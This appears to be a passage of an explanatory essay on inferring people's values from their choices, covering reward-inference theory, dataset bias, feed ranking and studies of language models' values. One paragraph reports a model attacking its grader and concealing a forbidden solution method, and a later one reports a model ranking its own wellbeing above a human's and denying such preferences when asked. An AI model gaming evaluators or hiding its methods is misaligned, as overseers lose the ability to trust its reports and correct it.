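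The difference in reward is also between having the picture and not having it, so it doesn't measure how much the owner enjoyed the concert. Someone might love their daily breakfast but see no point in a picture of it.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about the options when it can't observe them. At the funerals, $C$ held only one option, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the guests wanted. A model that wrongly included taking a picture as an option would infer that the guests didn't want pictures. A model that assumed a family in 1975 could take as many pictures as a family with smartphones would infer that the 1975 family hardly cared about lunch.

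Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also noticed a cheaper packet infers that she likes flashy wrappers, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

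In simulations on small grids, the robot's typical mistake about which options the person had did no harm, because the robot ended up with an equally good plan. Some mistakes even helped. But a few did a lot of harm, especially when the robot wrongly thought the person had the best option. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers nearly the opposite of what they want.

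### Any behaviour fits any preference

Everything so far assumes that Alice is noisily rational, but real people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long things will take and giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone isn't enough for a robot to learn both what Alice wants and how she goes wrong.

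Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, $p(R) = \pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume that the robot already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

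They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

So Alice's behaviour is compatible with her wanting the vase intact, wanting it smashed, or wanting anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly and are plainly absurd:

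| What Alice wants | How she acts | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She does the same things whatever she wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does at every moment | She always does what she most wants | Copy her, mistakes included |
| To do anything except what she does | She always does what she least wants | Anything she wouldn't do |

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Whatever the simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour is, a few extra lines of code can run it to find out what she does in every situation. A few more can create a planner that always does those things and pair it with a reward of zero. The absurd explanation in the first row is therefore at most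 slightly longer than the simplest one, and so are the other two.

The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe Alice's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is much longer but don't prove it, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

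Even if the true explanation of Alice's behaviour were short, a false one would be only slightly longer. It reverses everything she wants and has her planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. These two changes cancel out, so her behaviour is the same. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell an Alice who competently protects her vase from one who wants to smash it and always fails.

### What stays ambiguous even if Alice is rational

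Suppose the robot knows exactly how Alice plans and can observe her without limit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if Alice is noisily rational, the robot still could not detect two kinds of change to the reward function.

One kind moves reward around in time. Attach any number $\Phi$ to each situation, and change the reward for going from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ to

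$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. If $\Phi$ is 5 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, Alice gains about 5 when she enters the kitchen and loses 5 when she leaves. This doesn't affect which plan is best, so her behaviour can't show whether the reward is there. The change is harmless for the same reason, since a robot that learned the altered reward function would still make the right plans.

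The other kind concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a shortcut past the vase knocks it over half the time, and Alice is indifferent between taking it and not. She may value the shortcut at +2 when the vase survives and −2 when it breaks, or the other way round. The average is zero in both cases, so she behaves the same way. If the robot is then in a wider hallway, where the same shortcut breaks the vase only one time in ten, the averages become +1.6 and −1.6, and the robot cannot know which is right.

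Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When a robot moves to a place where actions have different effects, what it learned before may put no limit on the average reward of those actions. The result assumes that each combination of situation, action and outcome can have its own reward. A more restricted reward function, such as Shah and colleagues' list of features, allows less of this ambiguity.

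Watching Alice in both hallways would resolve the ambiguity in this example, because only one pair of values gives an average of 0 in the first and +1.6 in the second. In general, it helps to see people in varied circumstances, and a large record includes many. But variety doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their absurd explanations fit what Alice does in every hallway. It also doesn't protect a robot that is wrong about how she plans. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for many standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in the assumed value of $\gamma$ can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

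### Supplying the missing assumptions

People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into machines. One such assumption might be that people who avoid a vase for years are not trying to break it.

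Researchers already supply assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a program a list of the values that matter in a setting. The program learns from demonstrations what each value means there and how much weight each person gives it. In a simulation of drivers choosing routes, the weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want, like a new tenant who hasn't found the quickest way to the door. The paper proves that a program can infer such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

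Suitable normative assumptions rule out the absurd explanations that the theorem allows. But the behaviour can't show whether those assumptions are correct, because the excluded explanations fit it equally well. Asking Alice about the vase would help, although the robot would then have to assume she answered sincerely. Most people would accept that assumption more readily than a detailed theory of her biases.

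de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a reply that bears directly on the vase Alice never went near. People care about countless things that they never get a chance to show they care about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete stranger, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. Nobody needs to have seen the cousin run from a scorpion to know this. Scorpions threaten health, and almost everyone values health.

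On this view, people value many things because of what those things lead to, so a machine can infer some of their values from others. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam rates the harm of having flu at 100 and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The expected harm falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. A robot that knew her attitude to flu and her beliefs about vaccines could predict that she would want the vaccine, even if she had never been offered it.

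A robot that reasoned like this would probably spare the far-away vase. It could infer that Alice, like most people, dislikes losing money and sweeping up broken china. This seems better than pretending not to know where she started, because it uses evidence about what people want. It works less well for things people value for their own sake. If the vase is cheap and ugly but belonged to Alice's mother, the robot can't tell from general knowledge about vases how much it means to Alice.

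The reply is also subject to the theorem, because it makes a normative assumption, though a reasonable one, that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly. De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with how to extend values that a machine has already learned correctly, and any mistakes in those values will carry over.

### Choices also depend on beliefs

Miriam's neighbour may hate flu just as much but refuse the vaccine because he thinks it doesn't work. By the same calculation, the vaccine is worth nothing to him. A model that saw only who had been vaccinated might conclude that he doesn't mind flu.

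Hospital records show how much a choice can reveal about beliefs. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether someone ordered the test was associated with the patient's odds of survival, whatever the result. For 174 tests, the paper compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted three-year survival. Timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and how often staff ordered the test, was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

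A likely reason is that doctors order tests according to how ill they think a patient is. A blood test at three in the morning usually means that somebody is worried, while one at ten on a weekday may be routine. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar pattern among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Patients classed as having a life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest patients.

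A doctor who cares equally about all patients will still order more tests for those who seem to be in danger. A model that took the number of tests as a sign of how much doctors cared would infer that they cared five times as much about the sickest patients. Similarly, if a family album has forty pictures of a grandfather at Christmas and only three from the year before, the family may have taken more because they learned in November that he was dying, not because they had grown fonder of him.

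Researchers can sometimes design a choice so that a person's false beliefs don't affect it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare two short sequences of actions while holding false beliefs about the world, such as that a robot can pass through a wall. Their choice depends partly on what they expect to happen after each sequence ends. If both sequences end in the same place, people expect the same thing to follow, so a false belief about what comes next affects both equally, and the choice reflects only what they think of the sequences themselves.

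That method requires someone to pick the sequences and ask people to compare them. Nobody designed the choices in a family album, so a model would have to infer what the family believed from some other record. The date of the grandfather's diagnosis and the messages his daughters sent each other that November would help.

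## Training collections and feeds built on what people share

A training collection reflects the choices of millions of people and of the researchers who assembled it, whereas a family album reflects the choices of one household. A program can detect the combined effect of the choices behind a training collection.

Torralba and Efros (2011) showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that a simple classifier can often tell which research collection a picture came from. They trained it on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections, and it was right on 39% of new pictures, when guessing would give 8%. Some collections held mostly city streets and others countryside, so they repeated the test with pictures cropped to show only a car. The classifier still matched 61% of the cars to the right one of five collections, when guessing would give 20%. One collection showed most of its cars from the side,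 and another had many racing cars.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with much larger collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the web, and DataComp has a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages. A neural network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could look through as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

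As a check, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which picture belonged to which set, but on new pictures it did no better than guessing. The network's success with the real collections must therefore come from consistent differences between them.

The game compares collections only with one another. Torralba and Efros point out that comparing them with the world would require a dataset that represents it, which could be biased too. They also suspect that photographers frame objects in similar ways whichever collection the pictures end up in. If every collection has too many smiling faces, smiles won't help a classifier tell the collections apart. Similarly, comparing iNaturalist with eBird can't reveal a preference that both groups of users share.

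### Content or file size

The trace could come from what people photographed or from how collectors processed the files. Liu and He thought content mattered, because accuracy stayed well above chance when they blurred the pictures, changed the colours or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels (68.4%).

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that the classifiers rely mainly on the size of the original files. Researchers resize all the pictures before training, but this leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. To test whether networks use these marks, Saleknia and Sabokrou showed three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks attributed between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a typical size in CC, they attributed about half to CC.

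The textures show that the networks use size when it is the only cue, but not how much they rely on it for real photographs. To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used a model that places pictures with similar content close together. They sorted the pictures into three groups without using the collection labels, then matched each group to a collection. Only 47% of the pictures fell into the group matched to their own collection, so they concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the classifiers' accuracy suggests.

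This method can miss real differences, though. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cats, but only the animals in one collection wear collars. Sorting the pictures into two groups would probably separate dogs from cats, so the groups would match the collections no better than chance. A classifier that detected collars would identify the right collection every time.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found larger differences in content. They removed different kinds of information from the pictures and trained a new classifier on what was left:

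| What the classifier received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| A one-paragraph description | 66.1% |
| The outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| The whole picture | 82.0% |

A model wrote the descriptions from the pictures. Technical traces such as file size can hardly affect a sentence about a dog on a beach, so the descriptions are good evidence that the collections differ in content. These traces may not explain the whole gap between 66% and 82%, because a one-paragraph description also leaves out much of what a picture shows.

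### Whose choices the pictures reflect

Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products and logos on plain backgrounds. CC falls somewhere between them, with a lot of furnished rooms and clothing. They attribute the pattern in YFCC to Flickr's users, who often post personal photographs, landscapes and pictures of social occasions. YFCC's creators filtered these pictures very little, so YFCC is the closest of the three to a record of what people chose to photograph. But *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) explains that the look of a collection also depends on the cameras and on the collectors' taste in viewpoint and lighting.

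DataComp reflects different choices, including those of shops. A picture of a mug on a white background is evidence that a shop wanted to sell the mug, but it is little evidence of whether anyone is fond of it. DataComp also favoured pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, an older research collection that tends to focus on single objects. A picture of one saucepan would have been more likely to be included than a snapshot of a crowded kitchen. Zeng and colleagues think this preference may be why DataComp's pictures contain the fewest kinds of object.

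DataComp also used a model called CLIP to check how well each picture matched its caption. Zeng and colleagues say that this favours certain pictures, such as those with text in them. The check probably also removes some of the captions that reveal most about people's priorities. For example, someone might caption a picture of an old man on a bench "First day out of hospital", which explains why the picture was worth taking but doesn't describe what it shows. "Man sitting on wooden bench" would match the picture better but reveal less about what the photographer cared about.

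### Reddit votes as a test of quality

Developers of language models have treated sharing as a sign that a page is worth reading. OpenAI wanted a large and varied collection of text to train GPT-2, which it released in 2019, but many pages in Common Crawl were unintelligible and checking them by hand would have cost too much. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe how they instead collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit with at least three karma, which is roughly the number of votes for a post minus the votes against it. They took that score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting collection, WebText, had about 8 million documents from 45 million links. *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a later collection built on the same idea, OpenWebText2,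 calls Reddit's voting "decentralized curation by design".

These votes are choices by real people, but they are hard to interpret. A page linked from a post with three karma counts the same as one linked from a post with 30,000. Readers may have voted for a link because the page taught them something or because they enjoyed laughing at it. A page that nobody posted on Reddit could not be included, however many people loved it.

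Reddit's users also skew male and young. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2016, 71% were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In a public reconstruction of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI extended this kind of choice to pages that Reddit's users had never voted on. It trained a classifier to tell approved text, including Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit, from random web pages. This is the same task as in Name That Dataset, except that OpenAI then favoured pages that resembled the approved text.

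### Whose school newspapers get through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and tried it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The filter scored each article by estimating the probability that it belonged with the approved text. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average.

Each factor had a modest effect. For example, doubling local home values went with a rise of about one percentage point. But the effects add up. The published estimates imply a gap of about 14 points between a school of 2,000 pupils in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and a school of 250 pupils in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. Half of that gap comes from the difference between urban and rural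 counties. Individual schools vary a lot around these averages, since the factors leave about 86% of the variation between schools unexplained.

The filter scores articles from their words alone, without data on house prices. Among opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. The differences between schools may therefore come largely from what the students write about and how formally they write.

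The scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students. After allowing for the examiners' marks, essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group. The filter also tended to score fan fiction higher than poetry and plays by Pulitzer Prize winners.

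A filter like this can reject a student's report on a county fair even though no reader has judged it dull. The study describes a filter from 2020, so its figures may not apply to current filters.

### Places with fewer pictures and pages

The school newspapers show a geographical skew within one country. Gururangan and colleagues point to a similar skew in Wikipedia, which has fewer editors from rural areas and covers those areas less fully. English Wikipedia also reflects a mostly British and American view of the world. Of the ten people it mentions most often, seven are US presidents and one is Queen Victoria.

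Goldman and Tsotsos list geographical imbalance among the biases in image collections, and note that people who volunteer pictures may differ from the rest of the population in where they live and how well off they are. A collector could try to correct the imbalance by gathering a fixed number of pictures from each country. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that collectors already do something similar with subject matter, listing the kinds of thing they want, often with a target number for each, and then finding pictures through search engines or taking their own.

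Quotas produce a representative collection only under strong assumptions, including that pictures within each group are chosen almost at random. If tourists posted most of the available pictures of Kenya, a collection with the right number of Kenyan pictures could still contain far more safaris than family kitchens. Quotas also hide evidence about people's priorities. If a collector gathers 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of wheelbarrows, the totals don't show that people much prefer photographing cats.

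### What Twitter's ranking selected

Social media companies use people's choices to decide what to show them next. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested which tweets this kind of ranking selects.

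In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody read them early. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including what emotions the author expressed, how it made the reader feel and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it.

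The chronological feed already reflects a considered choice, because people decide whom to follow. Comparing the two feeds therefore shows what the ranking adds to that choice. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically differ from one another:

| | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
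| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

People reported feeling happier after reading the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly by whether users come back.

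These results don't show that the ranking gave people tweets they didn't want, since someone might honestly prefer the angriest tweets from each account they follow. But Milli and colleagues found from people's answers that they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had selected. Twitter's own randomised experiments had nevertheless shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

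The researchers built a third feed from the collected tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but it may have shown people more of the opinions they already held. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore please its users but leave them less informed about what other people think.

The experiment covered only ten tweets from each feed, and participants read them in a survey, where they may have been more thoughtful than during ordinary scrolling. They may also have given answers that sounded respectable, for example by not admitting to a researcher that they enjoy political insults.

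### The case for trusting choices

In a draft essay on designing around people's values, Edelman (2021) lists several good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. Choices leave evidence that others can check. People also learn their real priorities by choosing, since it is easy to say you want something and then not choose it. They know more about their own lives than a designer does, and they make many choices in private, where there is less pressure to impress anyone.

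Some choices are better evidence of a person's values than others. Spending £300 on a violin is better evidence of an interest in music than tapping a video of a violinist, because a tap takes no money and almost no effort. Unlike most clicks, a repost is meant for an audience, so it may reveal more about what a person wants their friends to see.

Edelman also describes ways that choices mislead. Someone may buy a car only because there are no buses. Friends may all stay in a city that each would leave if the others came too, which makes them look content. And a choice that someone regrets the next day counts as much as one made with care.

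The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan modeled this last problem mathematically. In their model, people have an impulsive side, which consumes whatever is in front of it, and a reflective side, which considers whether the time would be better spent on something else. The platform is designed to make its users happy, but it records only what they do, so it can make them worse off by showing them more of what holds their attention.

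A simplified version shows why. Suppose that after each post, impulse keeps a person scrolling with probability $m$. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to continue, and does so with probability $r$. The overall chance of continuing is

$$c = m + (1-m)\,r$$

and an average session lasts $1/(1-c)$ posts. With invented figures:

| | Impulse, $m$ | Reflection, $r$ | Chance of continuing, $c$ | Average session |
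|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful feed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 posts |
| A compulsive feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 posts |
| The compulsive feed after "improvement" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 14 posts |

The first two feeds produce the same pattern of long and short sessions, so a platform can't tell from session lengths which feed it has. In the third row, sessions are over 40% longer even though people, when they stop to think, are less inclined to continue. Repost counts have the same problem, because they combine reposts people made in a flash of anger with those they made because they thought a post deserved more readers.

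Milli and colleagues describe using when people return to a platform to help separate their considered preferences from the impulse to keep scrolling. The theory is that returning reflects those preferences better than continuing to scroll does, but people also return out of habit.

Another approach, which Milli helped to develop, gives weight to passive behaviour only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. Suppose a platform asks a small sample of users about posts they have seen, and they say they wanted 90% of the posts they saved but only 30% of the posts they lingered on. The platform can then give more weight to saving than to lingering, including for users it never asked. The answers serve the same purpose as the small survey of edelweiss and grass, but the weights will be wrong if people gave the answers they thought they should.

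### Ranking a feed by what people say they value

A platform could also ask people about their values directly and rank their feeds to match. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tried this with people's own X feeds. They used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, caring, tradition and humility. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, placing values on opposite sides when giving more weight to one often means giving less to the other.

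The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The system then ranked the posts by combining these scores with the weight the user gave each value. For example, suppose the system simply added the weighted scores, and a user gave caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of 1. A post that scored 5 for caring and 0 for achievement would get 10 points, while a post that scored 0 for caring and 5 for achievement would get 5 points and rank lower.

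The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In one, the researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's values. In the other, participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the new feed and their ordinary one, and had to identify which was ranked by their values. They could do this, but found it harder when the ranking combined values in more complicated ways.

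The new feeds were very different from the old ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 228 pairs of old and new feeds using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs of posts kept their order if there were no ties. Shuffling the posts at random would give an average of zero, so a low tau alone does not show that the new order reflected anyone's values. The evidence for that comes from the participants who recognised their own feed.

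People who hold a value may not want to read posts that express it. A humble person may not want to read about humility, and someone who cares about tradition may want to know who is attacking it. The scoring would miss the second case, because a post that contradicts a value gets a zero for it, the same as an unrelated post.

Recognising a feed is also different from preferring it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention an earlier study that ranked posts by a social value and found no measurable loss of engagement, which is encouraging for companies worried about losing users. A longer trial could let people switch freely between the two feeds and ask them every few weeks which one they were glad to have used. The platform would then have a record of anyone who kept opening the ordinary feed but said they regretted it.

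## What language models have picked up about people's values

Some writers on AI argue that language models acquire human values just by learning to predict what people write. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay, describes values as "absorbed from the human textual record" and then refined by feedback on the model's answers. A model that predicts text well has to pick up how people judge one another, because writing is full of such judgments. Writing also contains promises, which commit people to doing something, and excuses, which imply a standard they should have met. A Reddit post that calls taxes dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a model trained on millions of such posts learns what people complain about and how others reply.

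On this view, later training mostly selects from behaviour the model has already learned. The essay therefore expects models to be partly aligned by default, meaning they tend to follow human norms unless something pushes them elsewhere. It doesn't expect them to always behave well. It mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos tried to attack another model that was grading its work, and that it sometimes reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. People under pressure cut corners in similar ways, and the essay concludes that models "inherit all of us", including people's faults.

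The essay also raises the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not necessarily a saint. It answers that later training can build on a model's similar range. This is a reasonable defence of training on human text, but the essay thereby concedes that a model can represent values without following them.

Saying that a model has "absorbed" people's values could mean three things. The model may be able to predict what people value, as a good salesperson can. It may act on those values itself. It may also have learned them from what people chose to write about, rather than from passages where they state their values. Good predictions alone wouldn't show that a model acts on the values or how it learned them.

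### Predicting survey answers

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics, so researchers can compare its results with what models predict. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of its questions to four models. For each of 13 countries, they told the model that the user came from there, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say. They then measured how far the model's answer was from the country's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

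| | Plain question in English | Told the user's country | Answering as a local | Predicting a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Three of the four models came closest when they were asked to predict, while Claude did about equally well whenever the question mentioned the country. The models improved most on topics such as religion, gender roles and work, and had more trouble with democracy and trust in institutions.

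Each model gave a single answer, so its distance usually can't be zero. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the best answer is yes, but its distance is still 0.4. Some of GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.27 therefore reflects disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the model.

Models can also predict what people believe about one another. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate how willing people in 125 countries think others are to contribute money to climate action. The better estimates, particularly Claude's, differed from the Gallup World Poll's figures by about 5 percentage points on average, making them about as accurate as a statistical model's.

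Predicting one person's answers is much harder. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a simple table that predicts answers from people's demographic traits. On an American survey, the best model tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, every model that had to give a single answer was 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the table. Claude Haiku, for example, got 17% right, while the table got 39%. The table has an advantage because it is built from real survey answers, which is also a reason to keep running surveys.

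Models can also misjudge how values change over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compares predicted and actual shifts in survey answers between years. Llama 3.3 70B underestimated the shift in the importance of religion in the United States, missed the one in Australia and got the direction wrong in India. When questions gave no date, the models' answers matched an earlier survey more often than the newest one. This may be because training text has built up over decades and contains many opinions that people no longer hold.

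### Which populations the models fit worst

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that models simulate people from Australia, North America and Europe more accurately than people from the Middle East, including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Accuracy tends to be higher for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. Powdthavee and Geiger's models also did worse in poorer and less connected countries. Countries where fewer people go online probably produce less text for models to learn from, which could explain the pattern. But these countries differ in many other ways, so the correlations don't establish the cause.

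Jordan was also where three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested improved most when asked to predict local answers. The two findings are compatible because the models' ordinary answers were far from Jordanian ones, which left plenty of room for improvement.

A model can match one country's people best on some questions and worst on others. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as people from five countries. On moral questions from the World Values Survey, it matched Americans best, with a score of 0.79 out of 1, and French people worst, with 0.68. On questions from a Pew survey about values and beliefs, Americans had the lowest score (0.63), although that figure is much less precise. *PALMs* also found that training a model on survey answers can make it worse at representing a population.

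Models' answers also resemble some people within a country more than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in Israel and 29 European countries. The researchers didn't tell the models whom to imitate, so the study measured whose values the models' own answers resembled, not what the models could predict. The answers were closest to those of richer and better-educated people and people in the more Western countries. A person's country explained about as much of the variation as 15 other facts about them combined, including education, income and religion.

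These scores are hard to interpret. On a five-point question, the score is 1 minus a fifth of the gap between the person's answer and the model's, so a program that always chose the middle option would score at least 0.6 for everybody. The ten models averaged between 0.58 and 0.75, on questions with various scales. The differences in scores between groups of people are more informative than the scores themselves.

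### When a close average is misleading

Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) showed that the same model can look close to Americans or far from them depending on how a researcher runs the test. He put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and squared the gaps between average answers. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. The model Mistral was 0.188 from the Americans when it had to explain its reasoning before answering and always chose the likeliest next word. It was 0.022 from them when it chose its words partly at random and Libovický averaged the results of many attempts.

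A model can match people's average answers to two questions and still miss or exaggerate the connection between them. For example, people who want religion to have a bigger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. When Mistral's averages were closest to the American ones, the connections between its answers were generally too strong. Its pattern of connections was at a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern, while the countries in the study were between 0.64 and 0.95 from one another. Libovický tested only small models, and larger ones may do better, but a study that reports only average agreement would not reveal the problem.

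Models may also have seen the survey results. Wightman and colleagues chose a different survey partly because the World Values Survey's questions and findings probably appear in training text. An accurate prediction about Egypt could therefore come from a published table of Egyptian answers. Powdthavee and Geiger ran controlled tests for this and concluded that their models were reasoning from the information about each country, not recalling figures.

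### Choosing between lives

Predicting survey answers doesn't show what a model would choose for itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' own choices are consistent enough to count as a system of values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, so that the model usually chose the outcome with the higher score. Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%.

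The researchers also varied the number of lives at stake. For each country, they fitted the curve

$$U = a\ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a single life in the other. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

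A mild preference can produce a large exchange rate when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that $a$, which measures this effect, is 0.2 for both countries. An exchange rate of 10 then requires a difference of only 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, between the two values of $b$. If each utility varies from one choice to the next with a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time.

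*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such preferences hold when the task changes. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, but 61% of them changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When it was writing a news article, it ranked preventing a death higher for all seven.

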